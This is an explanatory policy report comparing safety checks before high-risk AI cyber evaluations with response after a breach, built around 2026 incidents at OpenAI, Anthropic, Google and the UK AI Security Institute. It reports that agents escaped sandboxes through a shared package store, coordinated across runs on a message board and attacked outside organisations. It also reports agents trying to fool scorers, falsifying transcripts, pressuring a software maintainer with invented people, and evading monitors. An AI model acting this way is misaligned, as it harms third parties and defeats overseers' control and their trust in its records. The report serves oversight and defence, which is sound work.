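# Safety Verification Before High-Risk AI Experiments Compared With Response After a Breach

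## What a high-risk AI experiment is and when its safety can be checked

AI companies and public institutes test new advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. In 2026, some of these tests caused damage when the models entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing. Some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This raises the question of how much a laboratory should know about a test's safety before starting it, and how much it can leave to alarms and repairs afterwards.

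A high-risk AI experiment is a test or training run that could harm people or systems outside the laboratory if its containment failed. Containment is the set of barriers that keep the experiment's effects within its intended limits. A breach occurs when the experiment affects people or systems outside its authorised scope, whether because a barrier failed or because none was in place.

Many AI tests carry no such risk. A model that answers exam questions about chemistry only produces text. Hacking tests are different. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that whole cyber operations take place online, while a pathogen still requires materials and a laboratory. Testing what a model knows about viruses therefore doesn't create one, but testing whether it can break into a network involves an actual break-in, which is harmless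 only because of the choice of target.

### How a cyber evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A cyber evaluation tests an agent, which is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this format in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and fetch the flag by whatever method it finds. The network is often a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real one.

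The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from other systems. In Inspect, a widely used testing framework published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the controlling software runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model asks to run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation determines which tools the model gets and whether it can run code at all. Host isolation stops the model from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation determines which other systems it can reach, including those on the internet. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another, so an agent that can't get into its host machine may still have unrestricted internet access.

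Testers want a sandbox both to isolate an AI system and to measure its behavior. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines the term as a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment". The two purposes conflict because measurements are most informative when the sandbox resembles the real world, including the outside connections that isolation restricts.

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and evaluations need many runs. Anthropic's first cyber evaluation, in February 2025, had 40 challenges. ExploitGym, a later set of tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, has 898, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of how testers contain such agents. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs to look for any in which a model could have reached the internet.

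With that many runs, a breach that is unlikely in any single run can become likely overall. Suppose that one in 10,000 independent runs would lead to a breach. An evaluation of 1,000 runs then has about a one in ten chance of at least one breach, and a programme of 20,000 runs has a chance of about 86 per cent. Cyber tasks also make a breach more likely. They reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged a month later, and these habits lead agents to go beyond their task.

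### Why testers lower the safeguards

A publicly sold AI model comes with classifiers, which are programs that check its inputs and outputs and block prohibited requests, such as one for malware. The model's training also inclines it to refuse harmful tasks. A test with reduced safeguards turns the classifiers off, and some tests also use models less inclined to refuse. Anthropic's models kept their safety training in the evaluations that led to its incidents. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI test reached the AI platform Hugging Face. That test used models with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks and had no production classifiers (OpenAI, 2026).

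Testers measure a model without its protections to find out the most it can do. If a filter blocks the model's attempt, they learn that the filter works but not whether the model could have succeeded without it. They need to know this because someone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the filter, and because a developer can't decide how strong a filter to build until it knows what the filter has to block. A measurement without protections is usually called *pre-mitigation*, and one with them *post-mitigation*. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that policymakers need both figures and reports, from a survey of company disclosures, that developers rarely provided both.

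When testers remove a model's safeguards, the remaining containment alone has to stop whatever the filters would have stopped. Anthropic wrote that running without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and added that the protections on its public models would have blocked what its test models did.

Some testers open the network for the same reason that they remove the filters. AISI did so in its July 2026 cyber tests because it wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). No agent escaped the sandbox, but some acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those tested, wrote that the agents were authorised to attack only the simulated range, but the technical set-up let them go much further. Containing the agents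 within the sandbox therefore did not keep them within their authorised scope.

How realistic a test needs to be is debatable. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot reproduce real conditions perfectly and, after the recent failures, should not try. A closed test may therefore understate what a model could do with a full set of tools, and the testers would have to report that limit along with the score.

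### Other experiments with the same problem

Training can be as hazardous as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with tools and in a sandbox, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the first unauthorised internet access occurred during a training run in May, about six weeks before the evaluation that made the news. Training comes first, when developers know least about the model, and a run that rewards a shortcut through the infrastructure teaches the model to look for others.

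Researchers sometimes make a model worse on purpose to study how bad behaviour arises. Anthropic trained one on 80 flawed environments, mostly ones in which earlier models had found ways to cheat, and the resulting model would attack other systems to get a high score. The experiment was contained by design, because a second AI model made up the response to every command and the agent had no access to a real machine from which to attack anything. This setup is less realistic than using a real machine, and it is unsuitable for measuring whether an attack works against actual software.

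*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use as developers' use of AI models in their own research, development and operations. Giving an unreleased model to a company's engineers is often also an experiment, though the company may not think of it as one, because nobody has yet seen how the model behaves over weeks of real work with real permissions. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one such model after it worked around the controls on it. Internal use resembles an experiment less closely than an evaluation does, because it has no fixed task or planned end and therefore fewer natural points at which to stop and check.

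### One experiment from design to aftermath

A developer might want to know whether a new model can break into the network of a medium-sized company. When designing the experiment, the team chooses the simulated network, the version of the model and the number of runs, and decides which filters to switch off and whether to allow internet access. It also has to decide what is in scope, how to handle passwords and keys, what will trigger a stop and whom to notify if something goes wrong. OpenAI listed these matters for review after its models had gone out of bounds in outside tests. Changes are easy at this stage. For example, the team can simply decide to close the network to the internet, although this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

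During set-up, engineers turn the design into machines and connections, often with an outside contractor. Misconfigurations arise at this stage, such as a connection that is closed in the design but open in the actual system. Reading the plan will not reveal such an error, so someone has to examine what the engineers built. Siddik proposes that testers list every tool, credential and outward network path, and then try those paths before the run.

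Pre-test verification belongs to these two stages. It is evidence, gathered and accepted before the experiment starts, that the containment will hold. This requires checking whether the sandbox matches its design, which an engineer can do by inspection, and whether the design would withstand this particular model, which depends on abilities the test is supposed to discover. Somebody has to judge the evidence before it is accepted. This may be the team that wants the results or an independent reviewer, meaning a person or body that does not answer to that team.

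The decision to start a large evaluation can be made in stages. A team planning 1,000 runs could do ten first and review what the agent did before continuing. Safety evidence collected before the start no longer describes the same experiment if the model version or even one network setting changes.

In-run monitoring means watching the experiment while the agent is working, with the power to stop it. A monitor that inspects each command before it executes acts as another barrier. One that only alerts a person afterwards can shorten a breach, but the harm may already have begun. *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites*, in The Indian Express, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The monitoring system flagged an agent's forbidden outside communication within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer took it up three minutes later. The run eventually stopped.

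After-incident response starts when a breach begins and covers detecting it, stopping it, reporting it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Its speed can be measured from the alarm or from the start of the breach. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity went back as far as 25 July. The longer period is what matters to the people affected. Reading transcripts after a run has ended also counts as after-incident response, even when it uncovers the breach, because the run can no longer be interrupted.

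Responding well to a breach requires preparation, much of it at the design stage, because investigators can reconstruct an event only from records that somebody kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends what developers should retain as well as what an incident report should contain, and particularly emphasizes tool use and the written reasoning that many agents produce as they work. Anthropic could find breaches from April in a search it began in late July because it still had the transcripts.

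### Checks before a test and checks before a release

Most public discussion of AI testing is about checks before a company releases a finished model to customers. Manufacturers crash-test cars and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them, and this method suits products whose main danger is to the buyer. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a powerful model can do harm while it is still in the laboratory. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. A check at release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR pointed out that society demands strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the result.

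For the safety of tests, release vetting has a more basic problem than its timing, because it relies on dangerous-capability tests for evidence. A government that demands more thorough vetting is asking for more test runs, with fewer safeguards and in more realistic surroundings, but this demand does not by itself set requirements for the sandbox where they take place. METR's remedy includes testing earlier, at the latest before a model goes into wide internal use. That makes internal use safer, but it also means running the hazardous experiment when less is known about the model.

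A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model that drove the Hugging Face breach, a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to publish. American policy had this gap in the summer of 2026. President Trump's June executive order asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* reported. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want the order's framework to apply once a company starts using a model internally. They also suggest that Congress ask what developers do to secure the sandbox before and during a high-risk test, as distinct from what the test shows about the model. Outside evaluators have seldom been able to answer that question about the sandbox. Charnock and colleagues found that most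 had worked through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems.

Release vetting helps indirectly with later tests, because the results for one model give testers an idea of how strong the containment for its successor has to be. This works as long as the successor is not much more capable than they expect, but the next round of tests is meant to detect exactly that kind of surprise.

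### Three positions

Experts had opposite reactions to the breaches of 2026. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that such incidents are preventable with oversight and foresight. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor was glad the breaches had happened, because they were an early warning of attacks that criminals and states would soon be able to mount. Neither remark provides a rule for when a test may begin, but there are three main candidates.

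The strictest position is that no high-risk experiment should start until an independent reviewer has accepted evidence that its containment will hold. The opposing position is that laboratories should go ahead with reasonable precautions and put their effort into detecting, stopping and learning from breaches, since no advance check can find every flaw. A middle position would match the check to the risk. AISI gives similar advice for sandboxes, which it says should be more secure for more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations.

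## The test breaches of 2026 and what was checked before them

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations or people, and Google confirmed a similar case to reporters. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether a check beforehand would have prevented a breach. The relevant facts in each case are what the testers assumed about their containment, how much of that they had checked, and who eventually noticed the failure.

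### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package store, an internal service that supplied outside software under controlled conditions. Many sandboxes used the same store with the same login, so containment depended on the store as much as on the sandboxes. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how the company understood the threat at the time. The report refers to existing security reviews but describes no test before July of whether a capable agent could escape through the store.

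The first warnings came in May, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet. Its sandbox blocked internet access, so it tried to get out through the store, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that connected runs OpenAI had meant to keep separate. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden access at about that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board in early July.

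On 26 June agents in an evaluation gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents stayed active in the store for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover, took the store offline and revoked the agents' logins.

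OpenAI had a rebuilt store running within hours, with the routes it knew about blocked. Its report records three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the new store, all of which failed, but no wider test of the repair. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within a day, the agents had found another way out, and one of them opened a public web page just after midnight GMT on 8 July.

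The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and collected many internal passwords and keys. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Customers suffered less direct harm than this suggests. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an account that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tasks.

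Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort real signals from noise, flagged it. The company cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous agent system, but the company could not say which model was behind it. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

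OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July over a different event, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to the store and credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and connected the two events. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and shut down the last related version of the model on 29 July.

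OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the breach, counting from the web page on 8 July. The alert of 27 June matters more than that delay because it came two weeks before the intrusion and reached people who could have recommended a stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined part of the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that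 the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigation did not cover the decisions most relevant to pre-test verification. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers give the agreed window as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The May warnings, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the later break-in at OpenAI were outside their scope. The company's own account is therefore the main evidence for the decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July.

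The reviewers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples the reviewers found were small experiments, but they show that agents can falsify the records kept for investigators.

### Anthropic and the tests at Irregular

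Anthropic's models did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, because the connection was open in the test environments. These were supplied by Irregular, a security company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for several developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and neither company knew the connection was open until late July. Anthropic has since said that carefully validating every internet path before the tests would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

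The most serious of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked that company instead. It took logins and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. In a September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. In another evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

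These were six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a team that read a small random sample of transcripts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the breaches at the time, and nor did the two victims that Anthropic could reach by the end of July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic started searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified, or tried to notify, the affected organisations. The runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time for someone to interrupt the breaches.

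Anthropic's AI-assisted search was fast but missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The set included a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to leave the task and could not. It then broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, changed system settings and saw one person's personal information.

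Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents makes this search more credible than the July review, which could not have passed the same test. Still, one Claude model was judging the work of others. Anthropic also found in a separate experiment that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

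Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been given false information and apparently believed it. In September it concluded that they had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most replays. Testers therefore have little reason to rely on a model's own restraint for containment.

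### OpenAI and Google at the same partner

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Google. On 29 July it notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model, which had also been told it was offline, had broken into a real website. The site happened to have the same name as the fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 case. OpenAI reported that Irregular had found related incidents involving other laboratories in the same testing environment. Because these customers shared one faulty set-up, a single inspection of it could have protected them all.

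Less is known about Google's case. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) relies on press reports, without a technical report from Google, and treats the detailed cause as provisional. According to those reports, Google's Gemini model entered protected systems at three organisations during an Irregular evaluation in May. Irregular's notification came in late July, and the public learned of the case in September. Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three instances, which is less reassuring than it sounds because Gemini had already gained unauthorised access. Google also said that the organisations had been informed. It had not disclosed the case at first because it judged that they had suffered no damage.

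OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute the open connection to a misconfiguration. But an unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, somebody opened the connection on purpose and the others made a wrong assumption about it. Under either account, trying the connection would have shown that it was open, but judging whether it should have been open would have required a written agreement.

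### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had accepted this risk with earlier generations of models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack but set no rules for their use of the open internet. AISI had not thought such rules clearly necessary for models with safety training.

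The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

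On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The agents had gone unnoticed for three days because the evaluation itself had no monitor. The team began reviewing the activity within minutes of the alert and ended every run within the hour. AISI therefore caught the breach while the agents were still active, which OpenAI had not done at Hugging Face and Anthropic had not done in any of its four incidents.

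### Tasks that could not be solved

In many of these runs, the agent was stuck before it went out of bounds. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

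Some of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym asks an agent to attack a program through one specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by its creators that 30 to 40 per cent of these flaws cannot be used for an attack. Yet models have solved all but 22 per cent of the tasks, possibly because they solved some without using the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this.

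The other laboratories' cases fit the pattern. The January agent at Anthropic had destroyed its own target. Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to real companies after failing to reach fictional ones. At AISI, a faulty instruction in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but agents also left that scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI's figures are correlations, and agents given more computation for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Impossible tasks seem to have made breaches much more likely without being necessary for them.

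A team can check for this problem before the start without knowing how capable the model is. In a simulated network, an engineer can test whether the intended solution works. ExploitGym tasks are harder to check, because even experts cannot always tell whether a software flaw is usable. OpenAI could still have left out the tasks that no model had solved, or cut short the runs that attempted them. It would have lost some information about the most capable models, since a test of maximum ability is meant to detect first solutions to such tasks.

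### Later cases and outside reviews

Signs of trouble were public before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included sandbox escapes but also faked results, so not all 44 were breaches. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report.

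In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. Google had also stayed silent over the summer, so the number of disclosed breaches partly reflects companies' willingness to disclose them.

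METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first review is a reason to treat such results as provisional, because a search can only rule out hacking in the transcripts it covers. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate and covers the automation of AI research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

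### Whether a check before the run would have caught each breach

The open connection at Irregular is the easiest case to judge. Someone could have tried to load a public web page from the test machine before the first run. The result would not have depended on the model's ability, and this one check would have protected every developer using that environment. Comparing the names of fictional companies with real ones would have removed another hazard.

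Inspection would probably have failed at OpenAI, because the agents got out in July through a flaw that nobody there knew about. A reviewer comparing the sandboxes with their design would have found them in order. Security testers who attacked the package store might or might not have found the flaw. But when the evaluation restarted on 7 July, OpenAI's records already showed that agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the store in June. A reviewer who saw those records would have had good grounds to keep the evaluation closed or to run it without the store. This depends on the reviewer receiving the records, which even the leaders of incident response had not. Better monitoring might also have been enough, because OpenAI estimates that the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

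A test of the network at AISI would have confirmed that everything was working as planned. Somebody would have had to question the plan itself, and ask why agents that needed to download tools should also be able to create accounts and write to strangers. A small trial would probably have helped as well. At a rate of 9 runs in 43, ten runs with Mythos 5 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one forbidden action. The true chance was probably somewhat lower, because the runs were not independent. Some agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. But unless somebody is watching and can block the action, such a trial reveals the danger only by letting a smaller breach happen.

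The table sorts the cases by what happened to the barrier. The judgements in its last column are inferences from the published accounts, not findings of any investigation.

| What happened to the barrier | Case | How the breach came to light | Would a check before the run have caught it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier defeated | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, 11 days after agents reached the internet | Inspection: probably not. Review of the May and June warnings before the restart: probably yes |
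| Barrier absent by mistake | Anthropic at Irregular, three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic's search of old transcripts, 23–24 July | Yes, by trying the internet connection |
| Barrier absent by mistake | Anthropic at Irregular, January | Found in August, after the first search had missed it | Yes, by the same test |
| Barrier absent by mistake | OpenAI at Irregular | Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July | Yes, by the same test |
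| Barrier absent by mistake | Google at Irregular, May | Irregular's notification in late July; public in September | Probably yes, though the cause is less well documented |
| Access granted by choice | AISI, 25–28 July | AISI's general security monitoring, after three days | Network test: no. Review of the decision to allow access, or a small monitored trial: probably yes |

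## The case for requiring verification before a test

After the breaches of 2026, advocacy groups, lawmakers and researchers made overlapping arguments for tighter control. Together, their points make a case for a mandatory gate, a check that a laboratory must pass before it may start a high-risk test:

1. The tester does not yet know what the model can do, and so cannot fit the precautions to its abilities.
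2. If containment fails, the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to the risk.
3. A breach can go unnoticed for months, so the laboratory cannot count on stopping it early.
4. Laboratories reuse the same set-up over thousands of runs, so one fault exposes all of them.
5. A laboratory in a race will invest too little in checks if it alone decides.

Therefore, no high-risk test should start until an independent reviewer has accepted evidence that its containment will hold.

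### How the premises support a gate

Testers run a dangerous-capability test because they don't know whether a model has the capability, and they have to design the sandbox under the same uncertainty. Models are harder to predict than ordinary software because developers shape them through training and can explain only parts of their behaviour afterwards. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the policy analyst Aaron Dorshow points out that nobody at OpenAI programmed the models to leave the sandbox, so engineers have no faulty line of code to correct.

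Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's evaluation. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) stresses that OpenAI chose the model, the test conditions, the goal and which safeguards to leave off. This readily suggests the principle that whoever creates a risk for others should show beforehand that it is acceptable. The argument for requiring verification before a test depends on that moral principle, because somebody could accept all five premises and still think that a laboratory may take the risk if it pays for any damage.

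Raftari argues for verification before a test because, even with better monitoring, an agent may do harm before testers can stop it. An alert, a person's decision and the stop itself all take time. Testers should therefore compare the shortest time in which an agent could cause harm with the time they need to stop it. If the harm could come first, the barrier has to contain the agent without their intervention. The long delays in detecting breaches in 2026, above all the seven months Anthropic took to find its January breach, also count against relying on quick detection. However, those delays partly reflect how little the testers were watching, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added monitoring.

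An early check takes little effort per run because its result can be reused. One check of the connection at Irregular would have held for every run until the set-up changed, whereas monitoring takes effort on every run. This advantage applies only to faults in the set-up, because testers can learn little from a single early check about what an agent will choose to do in its five-thousandth run.

A laboratory could make all these checks itself, but the case for an independent reviewer is based on competition. In a joint statement, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Experts explained to Fortune (2026) that a company that slowed down by itself could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both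 OpenAI and Anthropic, said on resigning in September that the two companies focused more on beating competitors than on safety, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

This evidence concerns the pace of development, and we can only infer that the same pressure leads to poor sandbox checks. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a company facing competition can still slow down for safety. The missing check at Irregular would have cost almost nothing, so a shortage of money cannot explain why nobody did it. Haste might explain it, if it left nobody responsible for the check. In that case, an independent reviewer would help even a laboratory that intended to be careful.

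### What the advocates ask for

Few of the people who make these points have asked for required verification before tests. Most of their demands concern the release of a finished model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May, before the breaches were public, more than 60 allies of President Trump signed a letter calling for mandatory testing and government approval before release.

The letter sent to the White House after the Hugging Face breach also left the decision to start a test to the laboratory, although its proposals would give the government more information about tests. Fifteen people signed it on 30 July, among them Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They asked Trump to investigate, with support from independent auditors,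 how the breach occurred, whether safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They also wanted rules on transparency about companies' internal capabilities, tests and incidents, on evaluation before deployment, and on oversight of the release of dangerous models. A later letter, reported by Semafor, asked the White House to publish its process for reviewing models before wider deployment.

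In September, a larger coalition went further, asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories, who include Consumer Reports and Common Cause, also want models to be examined more before both internal and external deployment. Examination would then happen earlier, but the signatories do not ask for proof that the examination itself is safe.

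Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (31 July 2026) comes closest of these coalitions' statements to a demand about containment. The signatories objected that companies can run consequential evaluations without enforceable standards for containment and independent oversight. They asked Congress to investigate the breach, consider whether development and testing need stronger legal safeguards, and ensure that outsiders do not bear most of the risk. They did not say what evidence a laboratory should have to produce before a test, or who should judge it.

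Lawmakers have also called for more testing without saying how to contain the tests. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar called for "regular mandatory independent safety testing", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the breach by asking what the risks would be if there were no other way to set up such tests. Casar has since joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until federal rules exist.

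Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, came closer to the idea of requiring a safety check before testing. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that, in a letter on 9 September, he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. His criticism implies that a warning should halt testing until somebody has established that it is safe to resume, but his inquiry itself demanded answers and documents. Other lawmakers put more weight on control and accountability once a model exists. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna wants civil and criminal liability, and that Congressman Ted Lieu asked Anthropic's chief executive to certify that the company could turn its models off.

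Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, says in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* that before building models, developers should have to demonstrate their means of control to "someone who can say no". Supporters of verification would apply the same requirement before a test. Covino and colleagues want to require safety cases for high-stakes deployment rather than for tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

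### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause in AI development but outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the general pace of progress.

Amodei has called for laws that would require companies to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, as well as models that passed certain capability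 thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no thresholds himself and would let a qualified agency set them.

The embedded evaluators would be outsiders with access similar to an employee's. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they would check whether a company follows the training and operational practices it claims to. They would also report incidents.

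The power to block training is the closest thing to requiring approval before experiments. An assessment before training could cover the sandboxes used in it, where OpenAI's problems began. But assessments are required at the start of training and of internal use, so a separate evaluation would not need its own. The mandatory outside tests would add more evaluations, and AISI's breach showed that a public body can also misjudge containment. Embedded evaluators could inspect a sandbox before a run, but their role is to verify and report, and regulators would have the power to stop the work.

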